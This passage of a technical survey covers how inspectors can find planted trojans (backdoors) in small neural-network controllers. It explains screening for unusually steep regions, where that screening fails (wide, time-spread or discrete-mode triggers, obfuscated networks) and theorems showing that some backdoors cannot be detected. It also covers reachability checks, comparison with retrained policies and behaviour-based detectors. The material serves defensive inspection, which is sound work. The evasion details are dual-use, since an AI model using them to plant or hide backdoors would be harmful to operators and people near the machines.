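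The method requires data that already contains the trigger, which an inspector usually doesn't have. It cannot distinguish a backdoor from strong overfitting or a genuine correlation in the data, so an expert has to judge each finding. A simple range check would also have found this trigger, because its maximum time-to-live was 66 and the normal values ran from 62 to 64.

A full list of regions would remove the first of these problems, because the inspector could group the gains of all regions instead of only those at available inputs. Nobody appears to have tried this on a controller.

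*CatchBackdoor* (2021) describes an older method for image classifiers. Starting from clean inputs, it follows the slope of certain paths through the network to construct a possible trigger, then counts how often inputs altered this way receive the same label. The method needs no triggered data, but it relies on the network's behaviour at clean inputs to indicate where the trigger is. Around an isolated bump in a controller, the gains are exactly those of the trojan-free control law, so they don't help locate the bump.

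Zhu and colleagues suggested using their bound on the number of regions to study the area around a suspected trigger, but their experiments did not include a trojaned network.

### Triggers that leave no steep region

The four premises show where the screen can fail.

The network is always continuous, but the code around it can introduce discontinuities. If a program switches between two controllers when a reading crosses a threshold, the action can jump even if neither network has a steep gain. The inspector has to read this code separately.

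This screen relies on the trigger set being small, because a wide trigger allows the action to change gradually. If the deviation of 1.5 in the cart example fell to zero over 5 units instead of 0.05, the gain would change by only 0.3, which is less than the size of the honest gain. Random sampling easily reaches wide triggers, so the difficulty is recognising that the action is wrong. There may be no logged behaviour to compare it with in states that the machine never visits in normal use.

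A small deviation requires a proportionally smaller gain than a large one, but it may still matter because its effect can build up. A lasting error like the one in the imperfect copy of the cart controller could be serious for a machine that works close to people.

**Known normal gains.** Some trojan-free controllers have very high gains, for example to keep an unstable machine upright or to switch quickly between full power in opposite directions. If normal rescaled gains reach several hundred, the gains in a trigger region that covers 0.5% of each axis need not exceed them.

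The screen also depends on which inputs the domain includes. A controller often receives a setpoint, which tells it what to aim for, and sometimes messages from other machines. Younesi and colleagues count the robot's destination among the inputs a trigger can use, and give the example of a robot approaching a particular waypoint at a particular angle. An inspector who fixes the destination at one typical value and lists regions only over the robot's position and heading could miss such a trigger.

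Screening by gain can also miss a trojan triggered by an input that takes only a few values. Suppose a mode input is always 0 or 1. The network can change from normal to planted behaviour over the whole gap between them, so the rescaled gain need not exceed 1 even if the action changes across its whole range. For such inputs, it is better to decompose the controller once for each allowed value and compare the resulting laws.

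A trigger can also be spread over time. A controller that receives the last ten measurements as well as the current one has a much larger input space, in which a planted sequence might be a small region with a steep edge. The screen would work in principle, but there could be too many regions to list. A recurrent controller carries memory from one step to the next, so a sequence could change this memory a little at each step while passing only through regions with ordinary gains. The planted behaviour would then come from the path through the regions, which a list of each region's control law does not describe.

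### How hard it is to rule out every trigger

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that proving a network has no trigger of any kind is very hard in the worst case. In the paper's version of the problem, a trigger overwrites chosen inputs with values from a finite list, and the task is to decide whether some choice of values forces a particular output whatever the other inputs are.

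Checking one candidate trigger means checking whether all inputs of a certain form give the same result. This is a robustness question, which existing verifiers can answer. Finding a trigger means determining whether any candidate passes that check. Wurm proves that this problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard classes of problem. Robustness questions are one level lower. Unless the hierarchy collapses, which most researchers think unlikely, no method can find triggers in every network with only a polynomial number of calls to a verifier.

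Trying every candidate may still be feasible for a small controller. If a trigger can restrict three known inputs, each with 200 possible values, there are 8 million candidates, and checking them all at one second per verifier run would take about 93 days.

Wurm shows that the problem is no higher in the complexity hierarchy when triggers can take any real value, but it is not known whether it is lower. His hardness proof represents true as 1 and false as 0, whereas a real-valued trigger could contain 0.5. In his network, that value makes a statement and its opposite both count as false, so the network no longer represents the original logical problem.

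### What the undetectability theorems prove

Wurm's result is about the hardest networks that could exist. A separate group of theorems shows that an attacker can deliberately produce models whose backdoors inspectors cannot detect. They differ in the models they cover and in what they allow the inspector to do:

| Result | Models | What the inspector can see | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, first result | Any classifier | Only the outputs | Polynomial |
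| Goldwasser and colleagues, second result | Random Fourier features, and random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | All the weights and the training data | Polynomial |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network that its supplier obfuscates after training | All the weights | Polynomial |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a random, compressing first layer and whole-number inputs | All the weights | Unlimited |

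*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) considers an attacker with a secret key who can change the classification of any input by altering it slightly. Its first result uses digital signatures to ensure that, without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input where the backdoored classifier and the original give different answers. This applies only to inspectors who cannot see the classifier's weights, so it does not limit decomposition, which uses them.

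Their second result holds even if the inspector can see everything, but it covers only two kinds of model. One, random Fourier features, is built from waves and is not piecewise affine. The other is a ReLU network with one hidden layer of random weights. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. Under standard assumptions in cryptography, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the tampered network from an honest one. The attacker can alter any input to set off the backdoor, so triggered inputs lie close to every ordinary input, and a search for a single isolated patch would be poorly suited to finding them.

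*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the earlier result to many more networks by allowing any training method, as long as the supplier then obfuscates the network. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is extremely hard to understand. The method converts the network into a logical circuit, obfuscates the circuit, and converts the result back into a network. The paper proves that, if a strong form of obfuscation exists, no efficient inspector can tell a backdoored network from an honestly trained one that has gone through the same process.

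The honest network in this comparison is also obfuscated. A network that reads individual binary digits of its inputs must respond sharply to tiny changes, so both versions would probably have many steep regions, and a screen for unusual gains would not distinguish them. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. A buyer can also avoid the problem by refusing an obfuscated controller.

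These results are consistent with listing every region, because they only cover inspectors whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the model. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of inputs or layers, so listing them all can take longer than that. The theorems also describe what happens as models grow, and guarantee nothing about a particular small controller. With four inputs and one hidden layer, the number of regions grows only as the fourth power of the number of units, so an inspector can list them all.

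The newest paper, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), shows how to plant a backdoor so that the backdoored and honest models have almost the same probability distribution. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power therefore cannot reliably tell which kind they have received.

With this backdoor, the attacker can add a secret vector to any input, which changes the input greatly but leaves the output almost the same. In a controller, this might mean a robot fails to respond to a large change in its surroundings. A screen for large gains would not find this backdoor, because the response is unusually weak.

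An exhaustive search can still find such pairs of inputs. But honestly trained models of this type contain them too, so finding one does not show that anyone planted it. The attacker has the advantage of knowing where the pairs are. Bogdanov and colleagues show that finding them without this knowledge is infeasible under standard assumptions.

The theorem requires the first layer to compress its input a great deal, with random weights that stay fixed during training. It does not apply to most small controllers, because their first layer expands the input, for example from eight measurements to 64 units. The theorem could apply to a controller whose first layer uses fixed random weights to greatly compress a camera image or a long history of measurements.

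Both this backdoor and the second one by Goldwasser and colleagues depend on the attacker choosing the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the buyer could supply these numbers instead, along with a way to verify that the supplier used them. This would prevent both backdoors without anyone having to detect them, but only when the buyer can specify the whole training procedure in advance.

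## Telling a trojan from an ordinary feature of training

Most of the steep regions that a screen finds will probably be unrelated to a trojan. Networks that nobody has tampered with also contain small regions with large gains, so the inspector has to find out how each region affects the machine and whether it has an ordinary explanation.

### Where honest steep regions come from

Some regions are slivers between two boundaries that almost coincide. Suppose two units switch 0.0005 apart and the network multiplies their outputs by 50 and −50. The gain between the boundaries is 50, which is steeper than the bump in the cart controller, but the action changes by only 0.025 across the region.

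In *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026) removed many of the boundaries in a small network with random weights, cutting it from 107 regions to 44 while barely changing its output (R² = 0.998, where 1 is perfect agreement). They removed units that were almost always off, merged units that behaved alike, and fixed almost-always-on units in the on state. One merge replaced two nearly parallel boundaries with a single one.

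An inspector should not simplify a suspect network this way before screening it. The program tests each unit on a sample of inputs, so a unit that is on only inside a small trigger set can look safe to remove.

Steep regions can also appear where the training data is thin. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, counted how many training examples fell in each region of several trained networks:

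| Data | Training examples | Regions with any examples | Share with one example or one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two noisy circles | 1,600 | 530 | 84.9% |
| Boston house prices | About 400 | 155 | 52.9% |
| Credit records | About 7,900 | 7,423 | 98.2% |

Only the house-price figure is strictly a count of regions with a single example, because a region in the other two networks can hold many examples of one class. But the credit network had almost as many regions as examples, so at least 93% of its regions held exactly one example. Sudjianto and colleagues consider the laws in such small regions unreliable. They did not count regions with no data.

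Controllers probably have even less training data per region than these networks, none of which is a controller. Cohan and colleagues trained each policy on 2 million time steps. By the single-layer estimate, a HalfCheetah policy with 32 units has about 3 billion regions over the whole input space, so at most one region in 1,500 could have contained a training state. In every other region, the gain is a by-product of what the units learned from states outside it.

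A steep response can also be correct. Suppose the cart from the first section, which moves by only 0.1u per step, must never have a next position above 0.8. With the usual cost and action limits, the best action is about −0.1x for most positions near the target. Between 0.808 and 0.9, the cart needs a stronger action to bring it back to 0.8 in one step, so the law becomes u = 8 − 10x. The gain there is about 100 times its usual size, in a region that covers less than 0.5% of the range from −10 to 10.

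Ordinary training can also produce steep borders between two lasting modes of operation. A robot that passes obstacles on either side has to switch from steering left to steering right as its position changes. If the switch happens within a few millimetres, the gain there is very large. Because the controller is continuous, it also steers straight at the obstacle from some position in between, which is a real hazard that can arise without a trojan.

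Crowded regions do not prove there is a trojan either. Zhu and colleagues note that they might surround adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. Networks without a trojan have adversarial examples too.

### How many suspects to expect

Suppose the inspector flags the steepest 0.1% of regions. The ACAS Xu network in "Listing every region and checking that none is missing" has 39,835 regions, so about 40 are flagged. The Rejoin policy has about 6.4 million, so about 6,400 are flagged. At ten minutes per region, checking the first list takes a day and checking the second takes six months of full-time work.

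A percentage threshold flags the same number of regions whether or not there is a trojan, so the number flagged is not evidence of one. A fixed limit on the gain is better because a clean controller may have no regions above it.

Grouping neighbouring suspects shortens the list. If groups contain 20 regions on average, 6,400 suspects become 320 groups. The inspector can then discard groups that change the action too little to cause harm. In the cart controller, where the gain near the target is −0.5, a lasting error of 0.05 in the action moves the resting position by 0.1. If the operator can tolerate that, the inspector can ignore any group that changes the action by less than 0.05, including the sliver above. If this removes nine groups in ten, 32 remain, which would take about five hours to inspect. These proportions are illustrative, as nobody appears to have measured them for a controller.

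Even a good screen produces mostly false alarms if trojans are rare. Suppose 10 controllers in 1,000 have a trojan, and the screen flags 9 of them along with a fifth of the clean ones. That makes 9 true alarms and 198 false ones, so a flagged controller has a 4% chance of containing a trojan. If further checks clear all but 10 of the 198 clean controllers and still flag 8 of the 9 with trojans, the chance for a controller that remains flagged rises to 44%.

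The inspector can put each remaining group through five checks:

1. Can the closed loop reach the region?
2. What does the action do there?
3. Does the deviation last?
4. Do policies retrained from trusted sources have the same feature?
5. Does a reference law explain it?

The first three measure the possible harm, and the last two look for an innocent explanation.

### Whether the machine can reach the region

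Each step moves the cart from x to x + u, and the triangular bump in its controller covers positions from 0.95 to 1.05. A cart between 1.9 and 2.05 enters the bump on its next step. Carts further out move towards the target by 1 unit per step, so one between 2.9 and 3.05 enters the bump a step later, and so on. The bump covers only 0.5% of the range from −10 to 10, but 7% of starting positions in that range lead into it. Fifty test runs from random starting positions would have a 97% chance of entering it at least once.

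For larger systems, Vincent and Schwager compute this set exactly by working backwards. If the machine's model is also piecewise affine, its next state within each region is Cx + d. Suppose the suspect region is the set where Ax ≤ b. The states that enter it in one step are those that satisfy

A(Cx + d) ≤ b

together with the half-spaces of their own region. A linear program shows whether there are any. Treating these states as the new target gives the states that enter in two steps, and so on. If none of them overlaps the machine's normal starting states, the machine cannot reach the region within that number of steps.

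The answer can be no more accurate than the model of the machine's motion. Most robots turn, which makes their motion nonlinear, so the inspector has to use approximate bounds or a simulator. Bounds that include every possible motion can prove that the machine never reaches a region, but they can also make an unreachable region look reachable. A simulator can show that the machine reaches a region, but it can't prove that the machine never will.

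A region that normal operation never reaches may still matter if someone can tamper with a sensor. *Angel or Demon* (2026) studies how methods that keep a network able to learn affect backdoors, and it describes triggers that fix a single measurement. In one, a simulated running robot's horizontal velocity reading is set to −5. In another, a lunar lander's left-leg sensor is set to 0, as if the leg were not touching the ground. The inspector should therefore ask which inputs an outsider could influence before dismissing a region as unreachable.

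### What happens once it gets there

The bump adds up to 1.5 to the cart's action. Its effect depends a great deal on exactly where the cart enters:

| Step | No bump, start at 1 | Bump, start at 1 | Bump, start at 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.705 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.853 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 2 | 0.426 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 1 | 0.213 |

A cart that starts at exactly 1 alternates between 1 and 2 forever. One that starts at 1.01 leaves the bump after one step and settles at its target about two steps late. The second result is far more typical, because the cart leaves for good after one step from about 87% of positions in the bump. The steep gain causes this by magnifying small differences in position about 30 times per step, which soon carries the cart out of such a narrow region.

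The flat-topped bump from "Screening for small regions with unusual gains" is much more harmful. Its central region, from 0.97 to 1.03, has the normal gain of −0.5 but the wrong offset. A cart that enters at 1.03 goes to 2.015 and then comes back to 1.015, closer to the middle of the region. Every cart that enters this region keeps returning to it, and at least 4% of starting positions lead to this cycle.

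Vincent and Schwager offer an exact way to check whether a deviation lasts. They find a region whose law has a stable resting point, choose a small set around that point from which the system always settles there, and extend the set backwards step by step. Every state in the extended set eventually leads to the resting point, so the machine cannot get stuck in a suspect region that lies entirely inside that set.

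Another approach is to find a stability function (or Lyapunov function) of the kind described in "Exact answers about controllers too large to enumerate". Yarbrough and colleagues train a ReLU network as the candidate function, check it on every region, add any violations to the training data, and repeat. In a small example with 16 regions, the candidate failed in ten. Their proof assumes that the closed loop is smooth, but with a ReLU controller it generally isn't, because the controller's gain changes abruptly at facets. An inspector would have to extend the proof before relying on it here.

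A policy can be unsafe even if the cart eventually settles. The cart that starts at 1.01 travels to 1.705 before settling, and would hit a person standing at 1.5. The inspector should therefore record the largest excursion as well as the final state.

The wheeled robot studied by Younesi and colleagues shows the difference. The control law that its network imitates makes a robot heading straight for the charger cover 4% of the remaining distance in each 0.2-second step. Multiplying the wheel speeds by ten raises this to 40%, so the robot would still close in on the charger, but at a dangerous speed. Multiplying them by zero causes no collision, but the robot stays where it is until someone moves it.

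### Comparing it with retrained policies

If the inspector can train new policies for the same task, comparing them with the suspect network may show whether a feature comes from the task or only from that network. The inspector should compare the policies' actions at the same physical states. Individual regions will not match because, as Sudjianto and colleagues note, the set of local laws depends on which solution training reaches.

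If the new policies take similar actions at a suspect state and the supplier's policy does something very different, there is more reason to suspect a trojan. If the new policies also differ from each other, the state is probably in a poorly sampled region, and the comparison provides little evidence about a trojan. A feature that appears in all of the policies probably comes from the task, the reward or the simulator.

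The inspector chose the suspect states because the supplier's policy is extreme there, so that policy will nearly always look extreme next to the others, even if it is clean. A fairer test runs the whole screen on every policy and compares the worst group from each. If the supplier's policy is clean and comes from the same training process as 19 retrained ones, it has only a 5% chance of having the worst group of all 20.

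The retrained policies must not share the source of the trojan. Rathbun and colleagues planted theirs through the simulator, so retraining in the same simulator could reproduce it with every new seed. Their trojaned wheeled robot accelerated and almost never turned when the trigger was present. If the retrained policies all did this, the behavior would look like part of the task. The inspector needs an independent simulator, or at least a version whose code someone has checked, as well as trusted data and reward code.

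Retraining may be impossible if the supplier keeps the training method secret, but a reference law can still explain some suspect regions. In the cart example with a position limit, the reference law has the same steep gain in the same region as the policy, because the limit is active there. This explanation should end the investigation of that region, provided that the limit comes from a trusted specification.

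### Detectors that run or probe the policy

Other detectors look for trojans in a policy's behaviour or internal activity instead of its regions. Vyas and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activity of 64 hidden units during 10,000 episodes without a trigger, then used them to flag episodes in which the activity looked abnormal. Three methods from 2026 need no access to hidden units.

Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, search a simulator for sequences of opponent actions that make the policy fail. They replay each sequence to confirm that it works, and can then plan around it when it appears in deployment. They count any sequence that leads to a low reward as a trigger, so the search could also pick up a weakness that nobody planted, and could miss a trojan that leaves the reward unchanged.

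*BehaviorGuard* compares the probabilities a policy gives to its actions with averages from clean runs. It relies on the observation that backdoored policies shift these probabilities slightly even without the trigger. The bump in the cart controller causes no such shift, because actions outside the bump are unchanged. A controller that outputs a single wheel speed also has no action probabilities to compare, so the method would need a different score.

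If the abnormal behaviour persists, *BehaviorGuard* can replace the policy's action with the most common one at the same time step in clean runs. This could be dangerous if the robot is not in the same place at that time step in every run.

In *PolicyGuard*, Guo and Huang (2026) fit a statistical model to clean runs and flag individual time steps where the model's uncertainty is very high. Uncertainty may also be high in a rare but harmless state, so this method has much the same difficulty with poorly sampled parts of the state space as a search for steep regions.

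| Detector | Access needed | Tasks | Main figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vyas and colleagues | Hidden units and a clean environment | Crossing a grid with lava | Up to 92% of triggered episodes detected, with 3% false positives |
| Chen and colleagues | Ability to run the policy in a simulator | Simulated humanoid contests, wireless networks, Atari games | Over 99% detection in the humanoid task. Detection up by more than 61.4 percentage points in wireless networks |
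| *BehaviorGuard* | Action probabilities and clean runs | Single-agent, cooperative and competitive tasks | Alarm threshold exceeded by 5% of clean runs |
| Guo and Huang | Ability to run the policy in a clean environment | Seven games | Average AUROC of 0.856 and 0.859 for two kinds of attack |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A value of 0.86 is useful for ranking steps but leaves many false alarms. A robot that acts every 0.2 seconds makes 18,000 decisions an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per decision would interrupt it 180 times an hour.

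None of these detectors appears to have been tested on a physical controller with only a few continuous measurements. The humanoid tasks have continuous states, but a humanoid body needs many more measurements than a cart or a wheeled robot. The published figures are therefore weak evidence of how well the detectors would work on the controllers that are easiest to decompose.

For such controllers, region inspection could find a trigger that never appears in a test run, and show exactly where it lies and how it changes the action. The other detectors can handle policies too large to decompose, and some can find triggers that span many steps.

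The approaches could also work together. When the machine's motion is too nonlinear for exact reachability, an inspector could use a search like that of Chen and colleagues to look for a sequence of events that brings the machine into a suspect region. During operation, the controller's code could compare each activation pattern with a list of suspect ones and switch to a simple backup controller if it finds a match. Nobody appears to have tested either combination.

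### What to record about a finding

Someone else should be able to reproduce the finding without repeating the enumeration. The record should include:

- the exact network file, its scaling code and the domain
- the activation patterns, laws and boundaries of the regions in the group
- one state inside the group, with the controller's action there and the expected action
- the starting states or sensor changes that lead to the group, and the model used to find them
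- the largest excursion and the final state in closed-loop runs
- the results from retrained policies and any reference law, including where these came from

The record should also describe checks the inspector could not complete. For example, "no route found in 10,000 simulated runs" is much weaker evidence than a proof that the region is unreachable.

The regions and their laws depend only on the weights, so they cannot show whether anyone intended the behaviour. Suppose a faulty sensor reported a position of 1 for a few seconds while the cart was accelerating away from its target. A network trained on the resulting logs could learn the same bump that an attacker would plant. An attacker may also choose a place where a fault would look natural, as Younesi and colleagues did with the charging station.

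Some features are harder to explain as accidents, such as a separate block of units that affects the action in only one region. Even this is circumstantial evidence, because ordinary training can also produce specialised units. Evidence of intent has to come from the training data, the code history, and records of who could change the weights. The operator should take a dangerous controller out of service without waiting for that evidence, because an accidental fault can do as much damage as a planted one.
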